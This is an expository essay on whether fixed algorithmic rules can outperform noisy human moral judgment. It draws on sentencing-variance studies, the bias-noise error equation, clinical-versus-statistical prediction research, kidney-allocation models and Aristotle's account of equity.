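# Can consistent algorithmic moral judgment outperform noisy human judgment?

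## Noise, bias and why simple rules often beat experts

Algorithmic moral judgment is the use of a fixed procedure, in place of a person's discretion, to settle questions such as how long an offender should spend in prison, who should go free before trial, or which patient should receive a donated organ. The procedure can be anything from a points table to a language model (an AI system, trained on text, that answers questions in words). Much of the case for algorithmic judgment starts from how people make the same decisions. In a 1974 experiment for the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts, fifty federal judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont read identical files on convicted defendants and wrote down the sentences they would impose. On the first file, one judge chose three years in prison and another chose twenty years and a $65,000 fine. *The Second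 Circuit Sentencing Study* (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974) reports that in sixteen of the twenty cases chosen as representative, the judges disagreed about whether the defendant should go to prison at all.

A rule would not necessarily have served that first defendant better. A rule that sends every such defendant to prison for twenty years is consistent but may be badly unjust. Still, in many fields of prediction, including psychiatric diagnosis and parole, formulas simple enough to work out by hand have matched or beaten trained experts, partly because a formula always gives the same answer for the same facts. It is unclear how far this result extends to judgments about what someone deserves or what is fair, and not only what someone will do.

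### Bias, noise and the error equation

*Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) defines noise as "variability in judgments that should be identical". Bias is the average error in one direction. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an extract from the book, illustrates the difference with teams of friends at a shooting arcade, each person firing one shot. A team is biased if its shots cluster tightly away from the bull's-eye, and noisy if they scatter all around it. One could predict where the biased team's next shot will land, but not the noisy team's.

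The two combine in a simple way. Suppose a right answer exists. Each judgment misses it by some error, and the bias, b, is the average of those errors. Any single error is then b plus a leftover, d, which is positive for some judgments and negative for others and averages out to zero. The square of the error is b² + 2bd + d². Average that over all the judgments and the middle term vanishes, because d averages zero. What remains is the error equation:

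**mean squared error = bias² + noise²**

Here noise is the standard deviation of the judgments, roughly their typical distance from their average. In Nesterak's interview, *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman called the equation "completely trivial" but also extremely important, because it gives equal weight to the two sources of error.

A rule that is more biased than a panel of judges can still be more accurate if it is less noisy. Suppose the right prison sentence is 60 months, and the case goes to one judge from a panel in which half would give 56 months and half 68. The panel's average is 62 months, so its bias is 2. Each judge is 6 months from that average, so the noise is 6. The mean squared error is the bias squared plus the noise squared, or 2² + 6² = 40. A rule that always gives 65 months has a bias of 5 and no noise, so its error is 25, lower than the panel's.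 A rule that always gives 67 months has an error of 49, which is higher. The rule and the panel are equally accurate when the rule's bias is about 6.3 months, the square root of 40.

All this assumes that errors are weighted by their square, which is a morally contentious choice in punishment. Under squaring, one miss of 8 months weighs as much as four misses of 4 months, and a month too many weighs the same as a month too few. Someone who cared only about undeserved months in prison would rank the 65-month rule below the panel, because the panel imposes 8 undeserved months half the time, an average of 4, while the rule imposes 5 on everybody. Courts can also reduce noise without a rule. If four of the judges decided each case independently and the court averaged their sentences, noise² would fall from 36 to 9 and the total error to 13, below the rule's 25, though every case would then take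 four judges' time.

Noise has three parts. Level noise arises because some judges are harsher on average than others. Pattern noise arises because judges weigh the features of particular cases differently, so one may be hard on fraud and easy on robbery while a colleague is the reverse. Occasion noise is variation in one person's judgments of the same case at different times. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*, a review of the book, gives the example of a radiologist who reads the same mammogram differently on different days. If the three parts are uncorrelated, their squares add up to the square of the total noise.

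Level noise would be the easiest to correct, since a court could identify its severe judges and adjust for them, but the sentencing data suggest that this would probably not be enough. When Partridge and Eldridge ranked 50 judges by severity in each of thirteen cases, 29 had an average rank close to the middle. Yet 26 of those 29 had given one of the ten harshest sentences in some case and one of the ten mildest in another. Only two judges were severe throughout, and only one was lenient throughout. Level noise was a bigger share of the variation in a larger survey, *Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981), which gave federal judges across the country sixteen invented cases of bank robbery and fraud, each described by seven facts on a card. In the answers of 208 judges, the facts of the case accounted for 45% of the variance in prison time. The judges' general severity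 accounted for 21%, and differences in the weight they gave to particular facts, above all the type of crime, accounted for another 22.8%. The cards gave little detail and the figures are rough, but in both studies pattern noise is at least as large as level noise.

Each judge saw each case only once, so we can't tell from either experiment how much of the spread came from judges' settled ways of weighing facts and how much from their mood that day. Partridge and Eldridge also warned against reading the spread as irrationality, because every judge might have a coherent explanation for all of his sentences, though there would have to be several different explanations. Both experiments are more than forty years old, but court records suggest that the problem has persisted. Using 2021 data on real sentences, TRAC, a research organisation that compiles US government records, found that the median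 prison term differed between judges by 16 months or more in half of the federal courthouses it compared. However, those judges were not sentencing identical defendants.

### Experts against formulas

A mechanical rule is a fixed procedure that turns the facts of a case into a verdict or score the same way every time, so it has no level, pattern or occasion noise. But it may be biased or omit something an expert would notice. Psychologists have spent most of a century studying whether these flaws matter more than the noise in expert judgment.

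In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 offenders paroled from three Illinois prisons, in the earliest comparison of expert and mechanical prediction known to Grove and Meehl (*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, 1996). For each offender, he counted how many of 21 facts, such as the crime, the sentence, the offender's age and the number of earlier offences, experts considered favourable or unfavourable. Three prison psychiatrists also forecast who would succeed on parole. They were slightly more accurate than the count in predicting success but much less accurate in predicting failure. They also left a good share of the cases undecided, whereas the count gave a forecast for everyone.

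By 1954 there were about twenty such studies, and Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, reviewed them in a short book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. The formula did at least as well as the experts in every study, after a later statistical correction changed the one result Meehl had scored for the experts to a tie. Some of the formulas relied heavily on subjective judgment. In a 1941 study, psychiatric staff rated schizophrenic patients on thirty points, several of them highly impressionistic, and a scale combined the ratings, using weights the researcher had chosen by judgment, to predict how each patient would respond to electroshock. Among patients whose illness went into remission, the scale predicted the outcome correctly for 90%, compared with 52% for the psychiatrists. Among those who did not improve, the figures were 85% and 49%. The scale used the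 same kind of first impressions that the psychiatrists used every day and differed only in how it combined them.

Meehl's book prompted many further studies, and the largest summary of them is *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald, Lebow and colleagues, 2000), which covers 136 studies of human health and behaviour. On average, the mechanical rules were about 10% more accurate. Depending on how the researchers ran the analysis, rules were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and experts in 6% to 16%. Grove and Meehl report the counts from one version of the analysis, in which rules clearly won in 64 studies, experts clearly won in 8, and the two were roughly equal in 64. A clear win meant a gap about as large as that between 60% and 50% correct. Of the results in those ranges, these counts are the most favourable to rules. The eight studies that favoured experts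 had nothing evident in common, such as a field or type of expert, and years of training and experience made almost no difference.

A second meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones), by Ægisdóttir and colleagues in 2006, covered 67 studies and also found an advantage for statistical methods. Palo Alto University's *What do recent meta-analyses reveal about the comparison of structured professional judgment* reports that this advantage was 13% overall and 17% for predictions of violent or criminal behaviour.

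In more than half of the studies that Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled, the rule had no substantial advantage. Grove and Meehl propose counting ties in favour of the rule because rules are cheaper. That is a sound argument about cost, but it isn't evidence that rules are more accurate. However, most of the studies were designed in a way that favoured the experts, who usually had all the information used in the formula and more. In no study did the formula have more information than the experts. If extra information were as valuable as experts tend to believe, they should have won in more than a handful of studies.

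### The model of the judge and equal weights

Robyn Dawes, a psychologist at the University of Oregon, argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that simple rules often beat experts because people are good at picking out which facts matter and in which direction, but bad at combining them. In a study by Hillel Einhorn of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, expert doctors examined each biopsy, coded its features and rated its overall severity. Their overall ratings had virtually no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a statistical formula that combined the features they had coded did predict survival.

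That suggests an experiment in which a formula based on a person's past judgments judges new cases in their place. The formula weights the facts the person had in each case to reproduce their judgments as closely as possible. For a judge's sentences, it might add a certain number of months for each earlier conviction, add more for a weapon, and subtract some for a guilty plea. This model of the judge usually does better than the person, although one would expect it at best to equal them, since it is fitted to their judgments and not to real outcomes. Dawes set out five comparisons, which the table below gives as correlations between predictions and the truth, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The text after the table explains the last two columns.

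| What people had to predict | Judges | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, from a personality test | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Graduate students' grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Graduate students' grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Professors' later ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
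| Values that experimenters gave to drawn ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Dawes at first credited the judge for the model's success. An admissions officer may weigh test scores and past grades sensibly but judge less consistently when tired, bored or suffering from a headache, or after reading a run of strong applications. The formula applies the same sensible weights every time. A year later, in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, Dawes (1972) wrote of this explanation, "I was wrong." He had asked a research assistant to build ten thousand formulas for each task with random weights, fixing only the direction of each fact, so that higher test scores always counted in an applicant's favour. On average these formulas did about as well as the models of the judges, and they did better on three of the five tasks. Formulas that gave every fact equal weight did better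 still on all five.

An equal-weight formula puts every fact on a common scale, so that test scores and grades, for example, vary by the same amount. It reverses any fact for which a higher number points away from the outcome, then adds them all up. This works because the exact weights matter little. If X and Y are unrelated facts, a formula that counts X double and one that counts Y double still correlate at 0.80. Weights estimated from a small sample also pick up chance patterns in that sample. Dawes estimated that it takes fifteen or twenty past cases for every fact in the formula before estimated weights do better than equal ones.

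The evidence on equal weights is mixed. In the larger pool of studies that Grove and Meehl describe, formulas with estimated weights performed best, and plain sums of raw scores did somewhat worse. Part of the gap may come from using raw scores, because Dawes himself called it nonsensical to add up facts on different scales without first converting them. Scaling also mattered in the one published failure of the model of the judge that Dawes knew of. Loan officers who predicted bankruptcies were right 74% of the time, and the formulas fitted to their judgments were right 72% of the time. When another researcher rescaled the skewed financial ratios used in the formulas, most of the formulas beat their loan officers. Predictions from a single ratio, assets to liabilities, were right 80% of the time.

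So the judges' individual weighting of the facts added little or nothing in these tasks. People contributed by choosing which facts to consider and deciding whether each one should raise or lower the prediction. The predictions were still not good in absolute terms. A dean complained to Dawes that a correlation of 0.4 for a formula, against 0.2 for an admissions committee, was twice nothing. Dawes answered that the dean had assumed, without evidence, that somebody could predict the rest.

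### What perfect consistency adds

The study of judgment has an equation that separates consistency from the other ingredients of accuracy. It belongs to the lens model, which pictures a person looking at an uncertain outcome through a set of facts, as a doctor looks at survival through a biopsy slide. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, give the full equation, which includes a term for knowledge that a simple weighted sum cannot capture. Earlier research had found that term to be small, about 0.08 on average, and they leave it out. That gives:

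**accuracy = match × predictability × consistency**

Accuracy is the correlation between a person's judgments and the real outcomes. Predictability is how well the best weighted sum of the facts predicts those outcomes. Consistency is how well the person's own weighted sum, the model of the judge, reproduces that person's judgments. Match is the correlation between the two sums' predictions, which measures how close the person's policy is to the best one.

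Suppose a parole officer has a match of 0.8 and a consistency of 0.7, in a task with a predictability of 0.6. The officer's accuracy is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 0.34. Replacing the officer with a model fitted to the officer's own decisions raises consistency to 1 and leaves the other two terms unchanged, so accuracy rises to 0.48. The proportional gain depends only on how inconsistent the officer was. With a consistency of 0.7, the model multiplies accuracy by 1/0.7, an increase of 43%. But an officer with a poor policy, a match of 0.2, goes from 0.08 to 0.12, which is still nearly useless. If the match is negative, say −0.5, because the officer has some important fact the wrong way round, the same multiplication makes accuracy worse, from −0.21 to −0.30.

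Real gains tend to be smaller than in this example. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) collected 35 studies comparing people with models of themselves, a method formerly called "bootstrapping". The models did better overall, but unevenly. For a large group of psychology students predicting grades, the correlation rose by 0.17. For psychologists and case managers forecasting which prison inmates would turn violent, it did not rise. In a number of studies, the model did slightly worse than the person. The gains were larger when researchers could check the judgments against an objective outcome than when they had only a test score or someone else's opinion. Moral questions are closer to the latter, which is a reason to expect smaller gains there.

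In the equation, "consistency" means how closely a weighted sum of the listed facts fits the person's judgments. A person can depart from that sum because of noise, or because they are responding to something real that it leaves out. This might be a combination of facts that changes their meaning, or a rare and decisive fact that the rule does not take into account, which psychologists call a broken-leg case. A model of the judge removes both kinds of departure. The small size of the omitted term suggests that this loses little of value in the tasks people have studied, but leaves open what happens on the rare occasions when there is more to lose.

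The model does not remove the judge's bias. The lens model equation cannot detect even the simplest kind of bias, because a correlation ignores constant differences, so a judge who adds a year to every sentence scores the same as one who does not. The error equation does detect it. The panel described earlier gave one defendant sentences that averaged 62 months when 60 was right. If a formula fitted to the panel reproduced that average, it would remove the noise but keep the bias of 2, reducing the error from 40 to 4. If the panel had averaged 67, the formula would give 67 months to every such defendant from then on, with an error of 49.

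Bias against a group passes into the formula in the same way. In his early account of why the method worked, Dawes said that the model filters out a judge's lapses only if they are not systematically related to the facts the judge is considering. Lapses caused by a headache meet this condition. But if a judge habitually adds six months when the defendant is unemployed, and employment is among the inputs, the fitted formula will add close to six months for every unemployed defendant.

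### When there is no outcome to check

Every comparison in this literature checked judgments against a known outcome, such as whether parolees broke the terms of their release or how many months the patients in Einhorn's study lived. Researchers could therefore show that the formula was closer. The sentences chosen by the fifty judges of 1974 had no such outcome to check against. Partridge and Eldridge could measure how much the sentences varied, because measuring noise doesn't require knowing the right answer. They could not say whether three years or twenty was closer to the right sentence, so they could not calculate bias. In the worked example, a rule with a bias of 5 months beat the panel and a rule with a bias of 7 months lost to it, but we could not have told the two rules apart without the true value of 60 months. Kahneman and colleagues accept this limit, writing that the error equation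 does not apply to evaluative judgments because it depends on a true value.

Dawes thought that formulas could still help when nobody can measure the outcome that matters. University departments, for example, would like to admit students who will flourish in the profession, which few could define and nobody can measure at the time. But they can name a few qualities that surely point that way, and add them up. His best example from public life has an ethical side. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to change to a hollow-point bullet, and civil liberties groups objected that it would cause far worse wounds. Two researchers, Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman, got the policymakers to say what they wanted from a bullet and asked ballistics experts to rate the candidates on each point: the power to stop an attacker, the risk of serious injury and the danger to bystanders. Nobody could agree on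 how to weigh the three, so the researchers weighted them equally. The highest-scoring bullet had more stopping power than the one in use and was less likely to injure, and the city council and the other parties accepted it.

The bullet case was easy because all sides wanted more stopping power and less injury, and one bullet improved on the old one in every respect, so the weights mattered little. Sentencing is harder. Clancy and colleagues asked judges to identify the goals of the sentences they had just given, choosing from deterring others, deterring the offender, rehabilitation, keeping the offender off the streets, and retribution. A majority named the same goal in only four of the sixteen cases. If one judge means to deter and another to rehabilitate, part of the apparent noise between them is disagreement about the purpose of the sentence, and we can't use parole records to determine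 which of them is right.

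## The case for consistent moral algorithms

Defenders of algorithms in moral decisions mostly start by arguing that much of the variation in moral verdicts has nothing to do with anyone's principles. No serious theory of punishment makes a sentence depend on how well the judge slept. If a rule removed that part of the variation without doing other damage, verdicts should improve even if people still disagreed about what punishment is for.

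### The argument in premises

No single author sets out the whole argument in this form, but its parts recur in the work of its defenders:

1. People reach different moral verdicts on the same case, partly for reasons they would themselves disown.
2. A fixed rule gives the same verdict whenever the facts are the same, so it removes this variation.
3. The rule need not add more error through bias than it removes by ending the noise.
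4. So verdicts that follow a well-chosen rule will be better, on average, than verdicts people reach case by case.

The sentencing experiments support the empirical claim that verdicts vary. Whether people would disown the causes of that variation is also partly an empirical question, because we can ask them. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021) point out in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* that people criticise each other's moral judgments for ignorance, confusion, strong emotion and bias, even while failing to apply the same standards to themselves. These influences are therefore errors by the judges' own standards. The moral part of the premise assumes only that a verdict should rest on relevant facts about the case, and that the judge's mood that morning is not one of them.

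Replying to a lecture that Sunstein gave for Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, the philosopher Ruth Chang objected that nobody can call two verdicts inconsistent without first deciding that the differences between the cases don't matter, and that this decision is a moral judgment. A parent who forbids a teenager to stay out late one Friday and allows it three weeks later may look inconsistent, but infection rates may have fallen in between. In an experiment where fifty judges read identical files, though, only the judges differ, and it takes little moral theory to hold that a defendant's sentence shouldn't depend on the judge's mood.

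Chang's objection is stronger where judges differ on principle. A judge would presumably disown a sentence she gave because she was tired, but a judge who is hard on fraud may have thought about fraud for twenty years and stand by every sentence. In the Oxford lecture, Sunstein reported that pattern noise, which includes differences like this, was the largest component of noise in his research with Kahneman and Sibony. So the noise that judges would most readily disown is probably the smaller part, and the gain that can most safely be expected from consistent algorithms is smaller than the full spread of sentences suggests.

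A fixed rule removes the variation almost by definition. In *The Misuse of Algorithms in Society*, a critique of Sunstein, Mills (2023) largely accepts the theory but warns that noise can return through measurement errors or through systems that don't always give the same output for the same input. For example, if two clerks code the same criminal record differently, even a rigid points table will give the same defendant two different results.

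The claim about bias is modest, since the error equation allows a rule to be more biased than people and still more accurate. But this shows only that good rules are possible. Sunstein conceded in the lecture that a "really dumb algorithm" could be free of noise and still be worse than human judgment.

Testing whether a particular rule does better than people requires first deciding what the right verdicts are and how bad each kind of mistake is, and both are moral decisions. In an interview, *Using Algorithms in Governance* (2023), Sunstein imagines an algorithm that awards benefits. It may be acceptable if it pays a million deserving people and three undeserving ones, but not if it pays ten deserving people and a million undeserving ones. Few would disagree about those extremes, but a real agency has to choose a point between them.

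### Sunstein on governing by algorithm

Kahneman and colleagues find noise in many public decisions, including bail and child protection, and they treat algorithms as one of several remedies. Sunstein (2022) makes a more specific case for using them in government agencies. In *Governing by Algorithm?*, he argues that when algorithms eliminate noise, they prevent unequal treatment and reduce errors. His examples in the interview are claims for disability benefits and asylum, where the outcome can depend on which judge is assigned the case.

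The point about equal treatment holds even where nobody knows the right answer. If two people have the same claim to asylum and only one gets it, at least one of the decisions must be wrong. A consistent rule would treat them alike, although it could get both decisions wrong. Sunstein argues that random errors do more harm than people often suppose, because they cancel out only in the average, while in practice the harm adds up. Granting asylum to someone who doesn't deserve it does nothing for someone else whom a judge wrongly turned away.

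In Conversable Economist's *The Benefits and Dangers of Decision Making by Algorithm* (2025), an economist imagines a loved one facing a bail decision before an unknown judge, and would prefer that an algorithm decide. This preference may owe as much to dislike of being assigned a judge by chance as to trust in the algorithm, since a family that knew its judge was lenient would presumably want to keep that judge.

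Sunstein wants agencies to consider algorithms where they lower the costs of errors and of making decisions, not to automate everything. He regards algorithms that decide as more controversial than those that advise officials. He also accepts that an algorithm can perpetuate discrimination when its inputs or the outcome it predicts reflect discrimination. In *We have a lot of phobias around algorithms*, he says that the moral case "starts to look really strong" when lives are at stake and an algorithm reduces both noise and bias, which is a stricter condition than the argument for consistent algorithms needs.

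A law review critique, *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, accuses Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein of treating AI as a silver bullet. The charge looks overstated, at least against Sunstein, given his concessions. But his test is most useful to an agency that already has an algorithm to compare with its officials, and it leaves open where the rule for a moral decision should come from.

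### Where a moral rule comes from

Designers can derive a moral rule from a moral theory, data on outcomes, or people's considered judgments, and the rule will have the weaknesses of its source.

A theory has the advantage of supplying reasons that anyone can read. *Automated Kantian Ethics* (2022) takes this route, building on the ethics of Immanuel Kant. But someone has to pick the theory, and Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg consider this the biggest problem, because ethicists support rival theories and it is hard to justify building in one of them. The candidates also have troubles of their own:

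- A program designed to minimise suffering would need to know how every option affects everyone in the long run. It might also find that the best option was to kill all humans now, since the dead don't suffer.
- Kant seems to have held that lying is wrong even when it is the only way to save a friend from an assassin. A programmer could write that rule down easily enough, but most people would reject the results.
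- W. D. Ross, a twentieth-century philosopher, listed seven duties, including fidelity, gratitude and justice, any of which can override another. This is more plausible, but the program would need some way to resolve the conflicts, and "justice" is too vague to program.

In the terms of the error equation, a rule that applies a mistaken theory perfectly has no noise and a large bias.

Designers of bail algorithms fit a formula to the records of past defendants and use it to predict who will flee or commit a crime. Anyone can check the predictions against outcomes, so rules of this kind have the best evidence of accuracy. But the rule inherits any distortion in the records. If it relies on arrests, and police arrest members of one race more readily, it could be free of noise and yet more racially skewed than human judges, as Sunstein acknowledged at Oxford. The rule also depends on what its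 designers chose to predict. Chang objected that a good bail judge cares about much more than flight and crime. For example, a defendant who has informed on his fellow gang members may not be safe on the streets, and being trusted by someone in authority may change a defendant's life.

People's moral judgments can reflect considerations like these, which no court record captures, but they also contain mistakes. Early versions of Delphi, an AI system that learned from a collection of human moral decisions, gave some alarming answers, including that the user should commit genocide if it made everyone happy. *Automated Kantian Ethics* attributes part of the problem to the lack of an explicit theory behind the answers, without which nobody can determine why Delphi gave them. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg also want to learn from people's judgments, but in a way that keeps the reasons visible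 and removes the mistakes.

### A rule for allocating kidneys

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want to work out which patient a transplant surgeon would choose to receive a kidney if he were rested, informed and impartial. Their example is a surgeon who got a call at 3 a.m. A car crash had killed a kidney donor, and the surgeon had a few minutes to decide which of his patients would receive the kidney. He was groggy, had no time to review the charts, and presumably liked some of his patients more than others.

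Researchers begin by asking people which facts about a patient should affect who gets a kidney, and which should not. They clarify vague answers, merge duplicates, add features that philosophers have proposed, and show the edited list to new respondents. In preliminary surveys, almost everyone accepted urgency, time on the waiting list and the likelihood of success. The vast majority ruled out race, gender, religion and wealth. Respondents disagreed about mental health, criminal records and the number of dependants.

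The researchers next need to find out how much each feature counts. People seem to be better at naming relevant features than at reporting their weights, much as Dawes found for expert predictions, so the researchers infer the weights from choices. Respondents decide which of two patients gets a kidney when the features conflict, such as when one patient has longer to live and the other has more children. They can also choose to flip a coin, which shows which differences they consider insignificant. Three features with two values each produce 8 kinds of patient and 28 pairs, but eight such features would produce 256 kinds and 32,640 pairs, too many for anyone to judge. The researchers therefore use the conflicts that reveal most about how a person weighs the features.

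A machine-learning program then fits a model to each person's choices, using some of them to build the model and others to test it. The inputs are features that people consider relevant, so the model should show which facts drove a person's choices. The researchers can compare these with the facts the person said ought to matter.

In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), Freedman, Schaich Borg, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues had already tried a simpler version for kidney exchanges, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. One hundred people recruited online proposed patient features, and the researchers kept the three most popular: age, behaviour that affects health, and general health. Another 289 people then chose between imaginary patients in all 28 pairings. A healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank won 94% of comparisons with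 other patients, while a 70-year-old heavy drinker with skin cancer in remission won 6.4%.

To turn the choices into a rule, Freedman and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each kind of patient a score, p. The probability that a respondent prefers patient i to patient j is then:

**P(i preferred to j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)**

The healthy young patient scored 1 and an otherwise identical patient with skin cancer in remission scored 0.236, so the model predicts that about 81% of respondents (1/1.236) would choose the healthy one. The scores do not show that saving the healthy patient is four times as important, and respondents never judged whether one favoured patient should come before two others. Freedman and colleagues therefore used the scores only to choose among sets of matches that all gave the largest possible number of transplants.

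In simulations of five years of matching, the exchange found a donor for about 62% of patients whether or not it used the scores. When it used them, the most favoured kind of patient got a match nearly twice as often as the least favoured. Almost all of the difference was among pairs that are hard to match, such as those in which the patient has type O blood. The results barely changed when the researchers replaced the scores with evenly spaced numbers in the same order, so the ranking mattered far more than the exact scores. They presented the work as a proof of concept and advised against using their scores in a real exchange.

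That trial pooled everyone's raw choices. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would first correct each person's model for ignorance, confusion and bias. This is the most ambitious and least tested step in the proposal. They take the idea from Thurgood Marshall, a US Supreme Court justice, who argued that Americans would find the death penalty unacceptable if they knew more about it. To correct for ignorance, researchers would give respondents different amounts of information, measure how their choices changed, and predict what an uninformed person would have chosen if they had known the facts.

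To detect confusion, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would vary the complexity of the comparison. If someone gives great weight to a feature when the patients differ in nine ways but not when they differ in three, confusion may be the cause. But the feature may also matter more in that context, and they admit that the two explanations are hard to tell apart. People also sometimes answer differently when the same kidney choice is repeated. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examines this problem, and the researchers would try to estimate and remove such effects.

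To limit bias, the researchers do not tell respondents a patient's race or religion, so these cannot affect their choices directly. But a postal code can stand in for race, so the researchers would also compare the chances of black and white patients who are otherwise alike, and adjust the model if those chances differed. This check requires data on race, even though the model does not use it.

The last step is to combine the individual models, but Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg leave the method open. Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017), in *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, suggest letting the models vote, or using only the values they all share. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) proposes keeping a range of value systems instead of merging them into one. On average, this produced matches that placed higher in people's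 own rankings, without reducing the number of patients matched.

### How a rule could be better than the people behind it

Conitzer and colleagues argue, against some other researchers, that a system which learns morality from people can exceed human morality, because mistakes peculiar to one person get "washed out in the aggregate". A rule fitted to people's verdicts may even contradict some of them. If a surgeon nearly always favours the more urgent patient but once, at 3 a.m., chose the one he liked better, a model of his choices will probably treat that choice as an error.

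Combining many people's judgments can improve accuracy further. Suppose there is a right choice between two patients, and each of 101 people has a 60% chance of making it, independently of the others. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. In kidney allocation, the "right choice" could be the one these people would make if they were informed and impartial; it need not be an objective moral truth. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg have this informed and impartial standard in mind.

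Removing noise from people's moral judgments may also remove things they meant. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed twenty members of the American public about kidney choices. Half of them used thresholds or other rules that a simple weighted sum cannot represent. One participant cared whether a patient had children but not how many, because they thought the suffering was enormous either way, whereas a weighted sum would count two children twice as much as one. Four participants changed their minds while explaining their reasons, and a model that averaged their earlier and later answers would describe a view they had given up. Keswani and colleagues conclude that a good model should keep people's considered rules and discard the noise in how they apply them, and that the usual linear models fall short. Twenty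 interviews can't show how often this would change who gets the kidney.

### Shared prejudice

Averaging removes only the mistakes that differ from person to person. If all 101 people are prejudiced against the same kind of patient, and each therefore has a 40% chance of choosing correctly, the majority will be right only about 2% of the time. A rule fitted to their choices would apply the prejudice more reliably than any of them.

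Defenders reply that people can inspect and correct a written rule much more easily than a human mind. The kidney trial's scores are eight numbers that anyone can read, and the simulations showed who would lose from them before any real patient did. An algorithm can also expose bias in the people it learns from or is compared with. In *Overcoming Cognitive Bias with Algorithms* (2023), a lecture published on the Blog of the APA, Sunstein describes how researchers compared judges' bail decisions with an algorithm's. They found that judges gave too much weight to the current charge and were swayed by the defendant's mugshot. He argues that nobody would have known about either bias without the algorithm.

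This reply works well when people recognise the prejudice once they see it, as with race, which most respondents already say should not count. Age is harder because the preference for younger patients may be a sound moral view or a prejudice that most people share. In the kidney trial, 80 of the first hundred people said a policy should consider age and 10 said it should not, though the researchers had used age as their example, which probably raised the first number. Inspecting the rule shows how much age counts but not whether the preference is a prejudice, and removing only what people disown will leave age in.

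The reply also depends on the rule being simple enough to read. A neural network might capture the thresholds and exceptions that Keswani and colleagues heard about, but nobody can read it like a table of scores. Designers may therefore have to choose between a rule that people can correct and one that represents their views accurately.

### Why automate moral decisions at all

The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, who worked on the kidney trial, grants that moral reasoning has no accepted mathematical framework comparable to probability theory. He nevertheless gives seven reasons to automate moral decisions in *Why should we ever automate moral decision making?* (2023), without claiming that they outweigh the dangers. Five have little to do with human inconsistency. A self-driving car has to brake or swerve before its passenger can take over, and no staff could review every sensitive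 advertisement shown to millions of users. An AI system may foresee the effects of a new drug better than people do, or may be cheaper. A large kidney exchange has too many possible matchings for a committee to consider, and a program that drew up a shortlist would need moral criteria to do it well.

Conitzer's other two reasons are closer to the argument from noise. The first is that people judge badly when they are tired, drunk, ill or personally involved. The second is that a policy fixed in advance is easier to check for bias than a series of individual decisions, and an AI system cannot take a bribe. But Conitzer points out that human review would undo much of the second benefit, because every decision to overrule the system reintroduces individual discretion. He suggests that a supermajority of human judges might have to agree to overrule it.

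Defenders of algorithms disagree about when people should override them. Kahneman wanted people to supply impressions and judgments as inputs and to step in only in emergencies, such as when a bank employee notices that the computer has approved a loan to someone with an arrest for fraud. Relihan, in *Should algorithms be in the driver's seat?*, quotes him from a 2018 conference: "You can combine humans and machines, provided that machines have the last word." His reason was that people override algorithms too often, based on impressions that are biased and noisy.

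Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would leave the decision with the surgeon. Their program would predict what he would decide if he were free of ignorance, confusion and bias. If the prediction differed from his own judgment, he would have a reason to reconsider or consult someone else. Most of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed would probably prefer this, since 17 of the 20 wanted cautious use of AI with substantial human oversight. But letting surgeons ignore the program gives up part of the gain in consistency, because who gets a kidney would still depend partly on which surgeon is on call.

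## The case for human discretion

A surgeon who ignores the program's prediction makes the allocation of kidneys less consistent, but he may also have noticed something about a patient that the program cannot take into account. Defenders of discretion, an official's freedom to decide a case without a rule that fixes the answer, think this happens often enough in moral decisions to matter. Some also think two officials can decide the same case differently without either being wrong. These arguments are separate. Someone could believe that every case has exactly one right verdict but that no rule can capture it, or that simple rules would do for most cases but that several different rules would be equally reasonable.

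### Aristotle on equity

In book V of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argues that equity, the quality of someone who does not insist on the letter of the law, is a kind of justice. It corrects the law where the law goes wrong by being general. He is answering the worry that if justice and equity differ, one of them can't be good, even though people praise both.

Every law is general, but on some subjects no general statement is right in every case. The legislator knows this and writes down what is right in most cases. Aristotle attributes the resulting errors to the variety of human affairs, not to the legislator or the law. When a case arises that the legislator did not foresee, the right correction is "what the legislator himself would have said had he been present". Aristotle compares this kind of correction to the lead ruler that builders used on Lesbos, which bent to fit the shape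 of the stone.

Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, gives the example of a restaurant that doesn't allow dogs. The rule excludes a blind customer's well-behaved guide dog, which the owner would presumably have let in, but it doesn't exclude a customer's bear. In Schauer's terms, the rule is over-inclusive for the guide dog and under-inclusive for the bear.

Aristotle claims less for discretion than some of his modern admirers do. He assumes that the law gets most cases right, and he says that a judge who corrects it should follow what the legislator would have wanted, even if the judge prefers a different outcome. This standard constrains judges only loosely, because two judges can easily disagree about what the legislator would have wanted.

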